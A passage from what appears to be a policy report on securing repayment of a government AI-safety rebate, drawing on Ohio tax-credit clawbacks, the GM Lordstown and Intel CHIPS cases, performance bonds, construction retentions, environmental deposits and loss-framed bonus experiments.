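| Ended the credit without clawing back money | 4 |
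| Changed the target or the deadline | 3 |
| Excused the company because of market conditions | 1 |

The five clawbacks totaled about $2.16 million, and two companies accounted for 97 percent of that. Signal Ohio, a news site, reports that the state expected these credits to cost it $117 million in lost revenue in the 2025 fiscal year. The auditors concluded that 39 of the 92 cases had no adequate follow-up. In 12 cases the department gave a reason for its response, but the auditors did not obtain supporting documents. Follow-up was worse for loans, with 19 of 20 lacking adequate follow-up, although most of those borrowers were still repaying.

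The department may be getting stricter. It took no action on about half of the cases from 2021 and 2022, but that share fell to 8 of 28 for cases from 2023, according to the Ohio Auditor of State's *Report Shows Lack of Compliance Among Companies* (2025).

Ohio pays the credit as a percentage of the payroll that a company actually adds, so the small number of clawbacks is less of a concern. Truepill, an online pharmacy, could have earned 1.483 percent of $6.2 million in new payroll, or about $92,000 a year. The auditors found that it had created no jobs, and a department spokesman told Signal Ohio that a company with no new jobs receives no credit. He could not say what happens when a company creates only some of the jobs. Judging by the table, the department often lowers the rate from then on and leaves earlier payments alone.

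Checking the companies' claims is harder. The auditors asked for documents supporting 14 of the credits that ended in 2024. In four cases the documents did not match the company's annual report, and in two there were no documents to compare. One of the two companies without documents, Findlay Machine & Tool, had reported creating more than four times as many jobs as it promised.

All of these figures concern jobs, so the Ohio shortfall rates are no guide to how often AI developers would fail. The evidence about the officials is more relevant, because they often took no action even with clear targets and an annual deadline, and a safety agency would have a harder judgement to make.

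### General Motors at Lordstown

The best-documented American dispute over repayment involved General Motors (GM), a profitable company that closed its car plant in Lordstown, Ohio. GM signed agreements with the state in 2008 to retool the plant, and it received $60.3 million in tax credits between 2009 and 2016. Accounts differ on how long it had promised to stay. The Associated Press (2020) gave the commitment as at least through 2027. The law firm Bricker Graydon's *Ohio Attorney General pushes for GM to repay $60M in tax incentives* gives 2028 for operating the plant and 2040 for keeping 3,700 jobs.

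GM closed the plant in October 2019, citing the collapsing market for small cars. In March 2020, Ohio's development agency told the company that it would recommend a full refund. According to ProPublica, a news organisation, GM wrote back in April, asking the state not to require repayment of "all, or a significant portion of," the credits.

In June, a headline in a local business newspaper quoted Ohio's governor, Mike DeWine, as "not actively pursuing" the $60 million. Within a week, Attorney General Dave Yost was demanding all of it. Yost argued that repayment would equal 1 percent of what GM had saved in 2019 by closing the plant. That implies savings of about $6 billion, which seems far too much for one factory, so the figure may include GM's wider cuts that year.

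In September 2020, the Ohio Tax Credit Authority ended the agreements and ordered GM to refund $28 million, or 46 percent of the credits. GM also had to invest $12 million in the surrounding Mahoning Valley by the end of 2022, in areas such as education, training and infrastructure (Selak, 2020). On the same day, the authority awarded a new 15-year tax credit worth an estimated $13.8 million to Ultium Cells, a joint venture between GM and the South Korean company LG Chem that was building a battery factory in Lordstown.

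Greg LeRoy, the head of Good Jobs First, pointed out that the new credit would offset the $12 million, according to The Business Journal's *Incentives Watchdog Says GM Should Pay More*. His point is only partly fair, because GM shared the new credit with a partner and Ultium had to create jobs to earn it. But the state was clearly deciding how much to penalize GM for closing one factory while trying to attract another. Lordstown's mayor, Arno Hill, said the authority had probably weighed the $2.3 billion battery plant in its decision, according to Bricker Graydon's *GM to repay $40M in tax credits for shuttered Lordstown plant*.

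Whether GM was treated leniently depends on the comparison. If the agreements had vested evenly from the start of 2009 to the end of 2028, about 46 percent of the money, or $28 million, would still have been at risk when the plant closed. If vesting had run to 2040, the figure would have been about $40 million, which equals the refund and the local investment together. The match may be a coincidence, but a proportional clause would have produced much the same result without six months of argument.

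The share of money that governments recover varies widely among cases that reach the newspapers, including two described by Mattera and colleagues. Dell closed a subsidised computer plant in North Carolina in 2009 and repaid about $27.5 million in grants and local subsidies, but refused to return an estimated $6 million in state tax credits that depended on jobs and output at the plant. Evergreen Solar had received $21 million in direct grants before it closed a factory in Massachusetts in 2011, and the state expected to recover only $3 million. Recovery may be quite different in smaller failures, which attract less attention.

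### Intel's grant

The US government gave up its clawback rights over Intel's grant before anyone had established a failure. In November 2024, the Commerce Department agreed to give Intel about $7.9 billion under the CHIPS and Science Act to build semiconductor plants, with payments tied to project milestones. By August 2025, Intel had received $2.2 billion, and the government had the right to claw money back and share in profits.

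Intel lost $2.9 billion in the second quarter of 2025, which made it doubtful that the company could meet the terms of the funding, according to ETCentric's *U.S. Is Taking 10 Percent Intel Stake in Equity for Grants Deal* (2025). Fortune (2025) reported President Trump's account of the negotiation: "I think you should pay us 10% of your company".

Under the agreement of 22 August, the government would pay Intel $8.87 billion in return for shares, according to a securities filing by Intel (2025). About $5.7 billion of this was the rest of the original grant, which Intel would receive early. The other $3.2 billion came from a separate programme called Secure Enclave. The government also gave up its clawback and profit-sharing rights over the $2.2 billion it had already paid. Intel said this was meant to create "permanency of capital".

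Five days later, the two sides amended the 2024 agreement to remove the milestones. Intel instead certified that it had already spent at least $7.865 billion, a much weaker condition because a company can spend the money without finishing a plant.

According to Reuters' *Intel amends CHIPS Act deal with US Commerce Department* (2025), Intel still could not use the funds for dividends or share buybacks, make certain deals that would change control of the company, or expand in certain countries. The government also received a five-year warrant, which is the right to buy another 5 percent of Intel at $20 a share. It can use the warrant only if Intel's stake in its foundry business, which makes chips for other companies, falls below 51 percent. When the shares trade above $20, the warrant works like a penalty for giving up control of the foundry.

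The public may not have lost money, since the shares could end up worth more than the grant. But Intel no longer has to return anything if it fails to build what it promised. The government has no seat on the board and has agreed to vote with the board on most matters, so it has little say over the plants.

The same exchange would be worse for a safety rebate. If the state gave up its clawback rights over Firm A in return for shares, it would lose money when news of an incident lowered the share price, so it would have a financial reason to hope that nobody examined the firm's safety too closely.

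### Why officials settle

A company that misses its targets is often in difficulty, and the state usually funded it to get something only that company could provide. Ohio wanted the battery factory, and the federal government wanted chips made in the United States. Demanding repayment puts the rest of that benefit at risk. The officials who decide often work for the agency that made the award, so a clawback also means admitting that they chose badly. Mattera and colleagues found that some officials played down their enforcement, apparently to avoid harming their state's "business climate".

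Officials can also avoid the question of clawback by changing the agreement before the deadline. According to Governing, a magazine about state and local government, companies fairly often get their job targets lowered after signing, usually without an announcement. These companies then count as successes, which inflates published compliance rates.

A firm that expects leniency has less reason to be careful. If Firm A expected to settle for 46 percent, the share GM settled for, the most it would spend on care because of the threat of clawback would fall from $6 million to about $2.8 million.

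Governments might face more political pressure to recover a grant after an AI incident than after a missed jobs target. When a company misses a jobs target, the public mostly wants it to keep the remaining jobs, but voters may want officials to punish a developer whose model has hurt people. A waiver would then be hard to defend, which would make repayment more likely than the jobs record suggests. But Firm A might also need the money to repair its model and compensate victims, and the government might depend on the same model for its own work. In that case, demanding $100 million could hurt both of them.

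### Would automatic rules solve this?

Mattera and colleagues at Good Jobs First recommend simple, consistent penalties that officials cannot waive. Four of Vermont's five main programmes had mandatory penalties without exceptions in 2012, so such rules are possible. The study graded the written rules but could not measure how much money governments recovered through them.

A clause in an agreement may also not apply automatically, because the parties can amend it, as Intel and the Commerce Department did. After a 2020 review found a third of Ohio's tax credit awards out of compliance, Yost called for changes that included a ban on modifications (Ideastream Public Media, 2020). A legislature can keep the parties from changing a penalty by putting it in a statute. The Commerce Department could not have negotiated away the ten-year rule on the chip tax credit, because only Congress can change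 the tax code.

Even under a statutory rule, someone must decide whether the condition has failed. In Ohio, much of the leniency came through findings such as "substantial compliance" rather than waivers. Officials who can't forgive the penalty may be more reluctant to find a breach.

Automatic rules also penalise companies for bad luck. Because market conditions were poor, Ohio decided not to penalise a company called MetalX. GM could make a similar argument about the market for small cars, although it chose to close the plant.

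At the 4 percent chance of an incident assumed earlier, about four in every hundred careful developers will lose the whole $100 million despite doing what the state wanted. Developers can predict this, so each will either want about $4 million more to take part or not apply. Small firms have the most reason to stay away because they are least able to absorb a large loss.

An official who could reliably tell bad luck from carelessness would do better than an automatic rule. If she excused every careful firm and no careless firm, a careful firm would expect to lose nothing and a careless one would expect to lose $10 million. The threat would then justify up to $10 million of spending on care rather than $6 million. Few officials could judge so well. Let *a* be the chance that she excuses a careful firm after an incident and *b* the chance that she excuses a careless one. The most that the threat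 can persuade a firm to spend, in millions of dollars, is

6 + 4*a* − 10*b*.

Discretion beats the automatic rule only if 4*a* is greater than 10*b*, so she must be more than two and a half times as likely to excuse a careful firm as a careless one. If she excuses half of all firms regardless of care, discretion achieves $3 million, half as much as the automatic rule.

Nothing in the Lordstown or Intel cases suggests that officials made this kind of distinction. They seem to have looked mainly at what the company could still do for them. A safety agency could reduce this problem by leaving waiver decisions to a body that did not make the award and needs nothing from the developer, and by publishing the reasons for each waiver. That body would still need technical staff to work out why the incident happened.

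## How do performance bonds and retained payments secure repayment in advance?

Ohio had to negotiate with General Motors because GM already had the $60.3 million. With a performance bond or a retained payment, a state settles who will hold the money before anything goes wrong. Both are common in construction, where clients worry, much as Firm A's state does, that work may pass inspection and fail later.

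### How a performance bond works

Under a performance bond, Firm A owes the state a safety result, and a surety, usually a bank or a specialist insurer, promises to pay the state up to a fixed maximum if Firm A fails to achieve it.

Suppose the state makes a bond a condition of the $100 million rebate. Firm A has to find a surety before January 2027, and the surety studies its accounts, debts and track record, much as a lender would. The surety charges a yearly premium, set as a percentage of the maximum sum. At a made-up rate of 2 percent, Firm A would pay $2 million a year. A surety that doubts Firm A's finances also asks for collateral, such as cash or a bank's letter of credit, which it can keep if it ever has to pay the state. Firm A also signs an indemnity, promising to reimburse the surety for whatever the surety pays out.

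The indemnity is the main difference from ordinary insurance. A driver does not have to repay the insurer after a crash, but Firm A would have to repay its surety, so the surety loses money only if Firm A fails and then cannot pay. Let *p* be the chance of a valid claim during the life of the bond, *B* the maximum sum, *K* the collateral, and *r* the share of the rest that the surety expects to recover from the firm. The surety's expected loss is

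*p* × (*B* − *K*) × (1 − *r*).

If Firm A is careful, *p* is 4 percent. With an even chance of recovering everything from Firm A, the surety expects to lose $2 million without collateral and $1.2 million with $40 million of collateral. The premium has to cover this expected loss, plus the surety's costs and profit.

If Firm A is rich, *r* is close to 1, and the surety has little reason to care whether the model is safe. Its premium therefore depends very little on safety, although Firm A still has the whole $100 million at stake through the indemnity. If Firm A has no assets (is judgment-proof), *r* is 0 and the indemnity is worthless. The surety then expects to lose $4 million on a careful firm and $10 million on a careless one. If it can tell them apart, it will charge the careless firm $6 million more, which justifies as much spending on care as the threat of full repayment would in a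 firm able to pay. If it can't, it will charge both the same, and a firm without assets has no financial reason to take care. The state gets its money back in all these cases, as long as the surety is solvent.

The wording of the bond determines who decides whether a claim is valid. Under a conditional bond, the state has to show that Firm A broke its promise and what the state lost as a result. The surety can dispute both points, in court if necessary, so the state would still face the attribution problem after the July 2029 incident. Under an on-demand bond, the surety pays as soon as it receives a demand in the agreed form, and Firm A has to sue afterwards to contest it. An on-demand bond is much better for the state but riskier for Firm A, because a government under public pressure might call the bond over an incident that had little to do with the result it paid for. A bond can also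 leave the decision to a named third party, such as an evaluator or an adjudicator.

A bond expires on its stated date, so the surety owes nothing for a failure that appears a month later. A firm may also be unable to get a bond. In Britain, many providers of surety bonds have tightened their conditions or left the market, according to *The Commercial Payments Bill* (2026), a guide to payment reform by the law firm Gowling WLG. In *Rebuttal Testimony of Douglas Emerick* (2025), from a New Mexico dispute over larger bonds for oil and gas wells, Emerick questioned whether the supporters' model of bonding, which he called theoretical, was practical in the surety and insurance markets. He also warned that vague definitions could become "open-ended triggers" that expand what operators must secure. Emerick was a witness for one side, but his point about definitions applies even more strongly to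 a bond against AI safety failures.

### Evidence from oil wells and mines

The best evidence on how firms respond to such requirements comes from Texas. A small driller can pollute the land, go bankrupt and leave the public to pay. A 2001 law required drillers to buy private cover for damage beyond what their own assets could pay. Insurers based each driller's premium on its ability to meet environmental costs and its history of safe operation, according to a summary by the American Economic Association. These correspond roughly to *r* and *p* in the formula above.

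If small drillers had been taking risks they could not afford, the new rule should have changed their behaviour most. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, tested this with administrative data, using variation in the requirement to isolate its effect. Small firms' environmental outcomes improved substantially and their production fell. Most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better environmental records. Some high-cost production stopped, and Boomhower notes that it may have cost society more than it was worth.

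So some of the gain came from a change in who was drilling. A bond requirement for AI rebates would probably also favour large developers, but it's much less clear that this would help. Larger drillers in Texas had better records, whereas several of the failures that AI companies disclosed in 2026 came from the biggest developers (who may also do the most testing and face the most outside scrutiny). The Texas rule also covered every driller, whereas an AI developer that disliked the terms of a bonded rebate could avoid the bond by not applying.

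The security that US regulators require for restoring mines and closing hazardous waste facilities often falls short of the real cost, according to the UC Davis School of Law faculty blog (2023). James Boyd, who reviewed American rules of this type, finds that they could be better designed but that they significantly improve cost recovery, deterrence and enforcement. The two views are compatible, since a bond that covers half of a clean-up is still far better for the state than a claim against a bankrupt firm.

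Some regulators let a company with a high enough net worth or credit rating guarantee its own obligations, with no bank or insurer behind the promise. US coal regulators allowed this practice, known as self-bonding, for the cost of restoring mined land. Several of the country's largest coal companies, including Peabody Energy and Arch Coal, went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016 with self-bonds outstanding. A self-bond gives the state little more protection than a clawback, because in both cases the state can collect only from the firm. A highly valued AI developer might well ask for the same concession, but its valuation would be poor security, since an incident serious enough to trigger repayment could also wipe out much of the company's value.

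### Retained payments in construction

Construction clients have long withheld part of what they owe contractors, usually 3 to 5 percent according to Gowling WLG. On a £1 million contract at 5 percent, the client withholds £50,000 as the work proceeds. It might release half when the building is practically complete and half when the contractor has fixed any defects. The client pays no fee, does not need to sue, and has some protection if the contractor goes out of business before fixing the defects.

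The contractor carries the opposite risk. If the client becomes insolvent, the contractor may have to join the client's other creditors in claiming money for work it has already done. Speakers in a 2026 House of Lords debate said that clients pay around 65 percent of retentions late and never repay almost 25 percent, though figures from a political debate may be rough. Small subcontractors suffer most because they have the least spare cash and could lose their retention if any firm above them in the chain collapses.

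The UK government's *Late payment consultation* (2026) announced in March that the government would propose a ban on retentions, to prevent losses from insolvency and from late and missing payments. Between July and October 2025, the government had consulted on two options, a ban or a rule that clients must keep retentions in a separate bank account or protect them with a guarantee such as a surety bond. Of the respondents, 87 percent favoured some reform. The resulting Commercial Payments Bill had reached its second reading in the House of Commons by November 2026, according to Clarke Willmott's *The Retention Ban* (2026). In early December, Travers Smith's *Commercial Contracts* (2026) still described the late-payment reforms as before Parliament.

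Under the Bill, firms could still agree new retention clauses for two years after the provisions take effect. Any clause agreed after that would be void. Clients would have until a "last retention day", three years after the provisions take effect, to return sums withheld under clauses agreed during those two years. A client that failed to repay a retention on time would owe an extra £40 or 50 percent of the sum, whichever was higher, plus interest. Gowling WLG does not expect the ban to start before 2030.

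The Bill defines a retention as a percentage deducted from what the contractor has earned and held until some condition for release is met. Lord Leong, the minister responsible, told the Lords that genuine staged payments would remain lawful, but that calling a deduction a staged payment would not make it lawful if its real purpose was security. He also said that in an escrow arrangement, where a third party holds money for the two sides, the third party may help to pass on money that is due, but holding it back as security for the contractor's performance could count as a retention.

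Many in the industry doubt that the replacements for cash retentions will be as good. Real Estate UK, a property industry body, argued that retentions give contractors an important incentive to fix defects, according to Mondaq's *Report Stage Completed, Third Reading Next* (2026). Lawyers quoted in Law360's *Retentions Ban Leaves Construction Facing A Risk Gap* warned that letters of credit or performance bonds might not protect property developers as well. Clarke Willmott notes that a bond costs money, while a cash retention costs the payer nothing, and that some clients will try to pass the cost of bonds down the chain. A small subcontractor that has to buy an expensive bond to win work may be no better off.

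### What retention would mean for a safety rebate

The ban covers only construction contracts, so it would not stop the British government from holding back part of a safety rebate. The main reason for the ban is also weaker when the payer is a state, because national governments rarely go bankrupt. Firm A would have more reason to worry about a new government, a budget cut, or an official who stretches the word "incident" to avoid paying.

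Retention also reverses the effect of official inaction. In Ohio, companies kept their money when officials did nothing, but a safety agency that did nothing would keep Firm A's retained money, however well the model had performed. The state could prevent this by releasing the money automatically on a fixed date unless the agency objects in writing first. British construction law has a similar device. A client who wants to pay less than the sum due must send a notice, and the Bill would require it at least seven days before the final date for payment. The state could also hold the money in a separate account, which would protect Firm A from a budget cut, though ministers rejected this option for construction.

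Lord Leong's distinction also applies here. If the state is paying for the evaluation result of January 2027, Firm A has earned the whole rebate by then, and anything held back is security. If the state is paying for a model that stays safe until 2032, each later instalment pays for a later result. The cash flows can be identical, but the second arrangement is easier to defend because Firm A has no claim to an instalment until it shows that year's result, so the state doesn't need to prove that anything went wrong.

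The US Clean Water Act permit programme already requires security for a measured result. A developer who fills in a wetland under a federal permit may have to build a new one to replace it. Since 2008, the rules have required financial assurance, such as a bond or insurance, based on performance standards for the new wetland. The security usually lasts only five to ten years, which UC Davis School of Law considers too short to tell whether the new wetland will work as intended. A programme can therefore define the result properly but release the security before anyone can observe it.

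MacKenzie, Ohndorf and Palmer model how much a buyer should pay in advance when the seller may be careless or may break the contract. In their analysis, these two dangers limit the advance to a specific level, even if the seller could expand production without limit. This suggests that the state should keep Firm A's January 2027 payment below the point at which Firm A would do better to keep the money and neglect the model, rather than simply hold back a customary percentage.

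### Deposits against the worst believable harm

The bonds described so far secure a payment, but some economists have proposed a much larger bond that would protect society against the harm itself. The idea grew out of a "materials-use fee" that economists suggested in the early 1970s. A firm using a dangerous material would pay in advance the cost to society of disposing of it in the most harmful way possible. As with a deposit on a glass bottle, the firm would get the money back if it disposed of the material safely.

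Perrings (1989), in *Environmental Bonds and Environmental Research in Innovative Activities*, extended this to untried activities. He worried about surprises like thalidomide, a drug that caused birth defects before anyone had investigated the danger. Regulators have no history from which to estimate how likely a new activity is to cause harm, and the innovator has little reason to look for dangers.

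Perrings replaces the missing probability with what he calls the focus loss, which is the worst outcome that would not greatly surprise the decision-maker. Nuclear accidents illustrate the difference. The Chernobyl meltdown may not have changed the calculated chance of a meltdown at similar plants, he writes, but it greatly reduced people's disbelief that one could happen. In the simplest version of his scheme, the size of the deposit is

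deposit = expected cost of the familiar parts of the activity + worst believable cost of the new parts.

The firm pays the deposit before it starts. The authority revises the amount as knowledge improves and, when the activity ends, returns the deposit minus whatever it needs to cover damage. Until then, the authority spends the interest on public research, so more alarming activities fund more research.

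A firm loses the use of the money it deposits, which gives it a reason to do its own research. Suppose an authority sets the deposit for a new AI system at $10 billion and the interest rate is 5 percent. The deposit costs the developer $500 million a year. If the developer expects a $100 million research project to persuade the authority to cut the deposit to $6 billion, the project is worth doing because it would save $200 million a year. A profit-seeking firm keeps spending on research until an extra dollar of research saves only a dollar.

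The deposit also affects when the firm launches. A one-year project with revenue of $500 million and costs of $400 million leaves $80 million after a normal 5 percent return on the costs. That is just enough to cover the interest on a $1.6 billion deposit at the same rate. If the authority asks for a larger deposit, the firm does better to wait and do more research, or to drop the project. Perrings compares the firm to a job seeker who turns down offers until one is good enough. The authority can therefore delay a dangerous product without forbidding it.

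Costanza and Perrings, in *A flexible assurance bonding system for improved environmental management*, presented the scheme as a replacement for regulation that they believed causes legal confrontation and government intrusion into firms. The scheme is attractive for AI because a developer that has not studied a danger pays as if the danger were real, whereas under a recapture rule that developer may have nothing to report.

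However, somebody has to choose the worst believable loss. For a chemical plant, that might be the cost of cleaning up a river. Some AI researchers believe that advanced systems could kill very large numbers of people, and a deposit that reflected this would be too large for any company to pay, so requiring it would amount to a ban. If the authority instead dismissed such fears as unbelievable, the deposit might be trivial. Serious experts hold both views, so the size of the deposit would depend almost entirely on which view the authority accepted.

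Although a study can in principle raise the deposit as well as lower it, Perrings also concedes that firms' own research is likely to play down environmental costs. This is one reason why the interest should pay for public research too.

### Objections from the economics of employment

Employers, like regulators, can't watch everyone all the time. In theory, they could require each new employee to post a deposit and forfeit it if caught shirking, but they rarely do. Shogren, Herriges and Govindasamy (1991), in *Limits to Environmental Bonds*, used research on why to identify three limits on environmental bonds: liquidity constraints, moral hazard and legal restrictions on contracts.

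A firm faces a liquidity constraint when it doesn't have the cash for a deposit. Most workers could not pay a year's salary to get a job, however honest they were, and a small AI laboratory could not deposit $1 billion, however careful it was. A deposit requirement therefore excludes poor applicants as well as careless ones. A firm can borrow the money or buy a surety bond instead, but then a lender or surety has to assess the firm, which brings back the difficulties with the surety's formula.

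Moral hazard can affect the party holding the deposit as well as the firm that paid it. An employer who holds a worker's deposit gains by accusing the worker of shirking. Perrings accepts that the problem may exist on both sides. In his scheme, the authority earns interest for as long as the deposit stays high, so it has a motive to find each new safety study unconvincing. The firm would therefore have a lot to dispute with the authority, which already holds its money, each time the amount came up for revision. Courts may also limit what the authority can keep, since in some countries they refuse to enforce contract penalties out of proportion to the loss.

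Shogren and colleagues worked through the example of pollution running off farmland, a hard case for any bond because many farms drain into the same river and it may be impossible to tell whose fertiliser did the damage. They also looked at other solutions from the labour market, including wages that rise with years of service and trust funds. A worker who earns less than she is worth at first and more later has in effect paid a deposit without ever needing the cash, and she loses it if her employer dismisses her. A retained payment applies the same idea to a firm. In a trust fund, a neutral party holds the money, so neither side gains from a false accusation. Such a fund could hold Firm A's retained payment or collateral while an independent body decided whether to release it.

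### Retention, bond and clawback for Firm A

Suppose the $100 million is at risk for five years, until January 2032. The state can hold back 20 percent, require a bond for the full amount, or pay everything at once and rely on a clawback.

With retention, Firm A receives $80 million in January 2027. After the July 2029 incident, the state keeps the other $20 million but cannot recover the $80 million unless the agreement also includes a clawback. The threat of losing $20 million justifies spending at most $1.2 million on care, compared with $6 million if the whole rebate were at risk. Waiting five years for the $20 million costs Firm A about $4.3 million at 5 percent interest, even if no incident occurs. That cost is mostly a transfer to the state, which has the use of the money in the meantime, but a start-up that borrows at 12 percent loses considerably more than the state gains.

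With a bond, Firm A receives the full amount and pays the surety a premium. At 2 percent a year, the premiums total $10 million over five years. If the bond shrank by a fifth each year, like the recapture schedule for investment credits, the premiums would total $6 million, but the state could claim only $60 million in July 2029. A surety with serious doubts might demand cash collateral for the whole sum. Firm A would then hand its rebate to the surety and also pay a fee, leaving it worse off than if the state held back the full amount.

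With a clawback, Firm A pays no premium and does not wait for its money. The state bears the risk that the firm will be insolvent by 2029 or that officials will back down from demanding repayment.

| | 20 percent retention | Full on-demand bond | Later clawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A's cash in January 2027 | $80 million | $100 million, less the premium and any collateral | $100 million |
| Cost if no incident happens | Firm A waits five years for $20 million | Firm A pays up to $10 million in premiums | Almost none |
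| Who has to start the dispute after an incident | Firm A, to have the money released | Firm A, once the surety has paid | The state |
| What the state has if Firm A is bankrupt by then | $20 million | $100 million from the surety | A claim in the bankruptcy |
| Who is exposed to the other side's bad faith | Firm A | Firm A | The state |

Firm A will try to pass on the costs in the second row. If it can choose whether to apply, it will want a larger rebate to cover the premium or the wait, so the state pays for some of its own protection. The protection is worth that expense when the firm is financially fragile. For a profitable developer that could easily repay $100 million, a bond mainly lets the state recover the money faster and avoid the kind of bargaining that followed the Lordstown closure. A clawback that officials cannot waive may be a cheaper way to do the same.

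The state can combine these tools, for example by holding back 20 percent, requiring a bond for another 30 percent, and making the remaining half subject to clawback. Firm A's state would then have $50 million secured after the incident, whatever the firm's financial condition, and premiums at 2 percent would cost $3 million over five years instead of $10 million.

### What a surety would need to know about an AI developer

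In some ways, a bond on a safety rebate is easier to sell than insurance against AI disasters, because the surety can owe at most $100 million. Compulsory insurance for AI developers, the subject of *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, would require an insurer to consider both the likelihood and the size of the damage. Firm A's surety needs to know only the likelihood, what it can recover from the firm, and clearly what counts as a claim.

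The difficult part is estimating the likelihood of a claim. Texas insurers could look at a driller's safety record, and one well is a lot like another. AI developers have short records, and they replace their models so often that an old model's record may be a poor guide to the next. Suppose the surety can only estimate the chance of a claim as between 4 and 10 percent. For a firm with no assets, the expected loss is between $4 million and $10 million, and a cautious surety will charge near the top of the range. Careful developers would be paying for careless ones, and some would give up the rebate rather than buy the bond.

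Several developers might also fail together. Suppose a surety has written $100 million bonds for ten developers without assets, each with a 4 percent chance of a claim. It expects to pay out $40 million in total. If the failures are independent, it will almost never have to pay more than a few claims. But AI developers use similar methods, so a newly discovered attack might defeat the safeguards of all ten. In the extreme case where they always fail together, the expected payout is still $40 million, but the surety has a 4 percent chance of owing $1 billion at once. It would need far more capital to back the same bonds, and would charge for that capital. If a state accepted all ten bonds from one small surety, the surety could be unable to pay when the developers failed.

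The surety would also want a trigger it can check. It can price a bond tied to a yearly evaluation with a published pass mark, because it can run similar tests before it signs. If the trigger is instead an incident "due to" work done years earlier, the surety's liability depends on what a court or agency later decides.

Unlike the state, a surety that carried real risk could refuse to sign the bond until Firm A opened its training records and internal test results, and it could raise the premium if it disliked what it found. That would help with the moral hazard problem. But the surety would need staff who understand the records, and it would compete for them with the developers and the evaluators.

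## Does the threat of repayment change what firms do?

In theory, putting the whole $100 million at risk gives Firm A a reason to spend up to $6 million on extra care. No known study has tested whether firms respond this way to a safety rebate they may have to repay. The closest evidence comes from bonuses that teachers and car dealers received in advance and could lose, and from rules that let companies take back executives' pay.

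### Prepaid bonuses for teachers

Most people mind losing $100 more than they enjoy gaining $100, a tendency psychologists call loss aversion. Some economists have therefore suggested that an employer could get more work for the same money by paying a bonus first and reclaiming it from anyone who misses the target. Researchers call this a loss-framed bonus and call an ordinary bonus, paid afterwards, gain-framed.

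Fryer, Levitt and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the Efficacy of Teacher Incentives through Framing*, tested the threat of repayment on teachers between 2010 and 2012 in nine schools in Chicago Heights, a mostly low-income district south of Chicago. They randomly assigned some teachers to a group that could earn up to $8,000 at the end of the year, depending on how much their pupils improved compared with similar pupils at other schools. Another group received $4,000 in advance, about 8 percent of an average salary, and signed a contract to return some or all of it if their pupils did worse than average. Teachers in this group whose pupils did better than average received up to $4,000 more. Teachers with the same results therefore received the same total under either bonus. A control group received no bonus.

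In the first year, the prepaid bonus raised maths scores by 0.234 standard deviations, enough to move a median pupil to about the 59th percentile. The ordinary bonus raised them by about 0.1, too little to distinguish from chance. In the second year, neither bonus had any effect. Over both years, the estimates were 0.124 for the prepaid bonus and 0.051 for the ordinary one, and the gap between them is not much larger than the margin of error on either figure.

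Fryer and colleagues think the design may partly explain the second-year result. The teachers' union had insisted that everyone who took part in both years should have a bonus in at least one of them, so teachers moved between groups and every group had faced an incentive at some point. They also accept that the effect may not replicate. The published estimates are lower than the early ones in *Enhancing the Efficacy of Teacher Incentives through Loss Aversion* (Fryer, Levitt and colleagues, 2012), which put the gain from the prepaid bonus at between 0.201 and 0.398 standard deviations.

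Later work has been less favourable to loss-framed bonuses. Ferraro and Tracy (2022), in *A reassessment of the potential for loss-framed incentive contracts to increase productivity*, combined the results of earlier experiments and ran a new one. Of 26 experiments comparing the two kinds of bonus, 21 reported higher productivity when people stood to lose money. But the average gain was 0.33 standard deviations in the laboratory and only 0.02 in the field, and there were signs that laboratory studies finding no effect tended to go unpublished. In their own experiment the gain was 0.12 standard deviations, and they could detect it only among the 20 percent of workers who already preferred the loss-framed contract.

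### Car dealers

The best evidence on firms comes from a car manufacturer whose staff had read about loss aversion and proposed to use it by prepaying every dealer's monthly sales bonus. Pierce, Rees-Jones and Blank persuaded them to run a trial first, because prepaying a bonus amounts to giving the dealer an interest-free loan. The trial is reported in *The Negative Consequences of Loss-Framed Performance Incentives* (2025).

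The trial covered 294 dealerships and $66 million in bonuses. For four months, 140 dealers received their bonuses in advance and 154 continued to receive them afterwards. Each dealer had separate sales targets for two groups of models. A dealer that reached 110 percent of a target earned $700 or $800 for every car of that group sold in the month, so one extra car could be worth $22,300 to a typical dealer. Prepaid dealers who missed a target had to return an average of $28,306.

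Prepayment seems to have reduced dealers' sales by 2.31 cars a month, or nearly 4 percent. The estimate is imprecise (p = 0.086), but it implies that prepaid dealers lost $45 million in revenue over the four months, and that a year of the scheme across the whole network would have cost the manufacturer's dealers more than $1 billion.

The fall in sales came from the group of models with the smaller bonus. Average sales in the group with the larger bonus, where dealers had more to lose, barely changed, but fewer dealers finished the month just short of the target. Some sold enough to pass it, while others fell further behind, and there is some evidence that those who fell behind switched their attention to the models with the smaller bonus. The threat of a clawback changed what dealers did, but much of the change went into protecting the bonus rather than selling cars.

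Pierce and colleagues explain this with a simple example. A salesman can choose between two approaches that take the same effort. The first always sells 10 cars. The second sells anything from 7 to 14 with equal probability, which averages 10.5. If he earns one unit of money per car, he prefers the second. Now suppose he has received the bonus for 10 cars in advance, and each car short of 10 hurts him by an extra two units. With the second approach, he expects to fall short by

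(3 + 2 + 1) / 8 = 0.75 cars.

The expected pain is 2 × 0.75 = 1.5 units, which reduces the value of the second approach from 10.5 to 9. He therefore chooses the approach that sells fewer cars. Pierce and colleagues prove that loss framing cannot harm performance in this way if people can avoid a loss only by producing more. When someone can also avoid a loss by taking less risk or neglecting another task, loss framing could improve or harm performance. This may be why laboratory results, which mostly come from simple tasks, are more favorable than field results.

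How well the threat of repaying a safety rebate works depends largely on how closely the trigger matches the harm. If a firm loses the rebate only when its model does serious damage, avoiding the loss is nearly the same as avoiding the damage, and the extra caution is what the state wants. But if the trigger is a falling score on an evaluation, the firm can protect its rebate by concentrating on whatever the evaluation covers. It might also keep an old safeguard that reliably passes instead of adopting a new one that protects people better on average but scores erratically.

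### From people to companies

Loss aversion applies to money that a person already regards as his, and nobody in a large company feels that way about a tax credit. The finance department records the credit and notes that the company might have to repay it. The engineers whose care could prevent an incident receive none of the money, and some will have left by the time one happens. Teachers also learned their results within the school year, whereas Firm A's incident came after two and a half years.

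Pierce and colleagues argue that their trial shows loss aversion in firms. However, about 98 percent of the dealerships that sell this manufacturer's cars are privately owned, and many have small management teams, so they may behave more like individuals than like large companies. A start-up run by its two founders might react similarly, but there is less reason to expect this of a developer with thousands of employees and a board.

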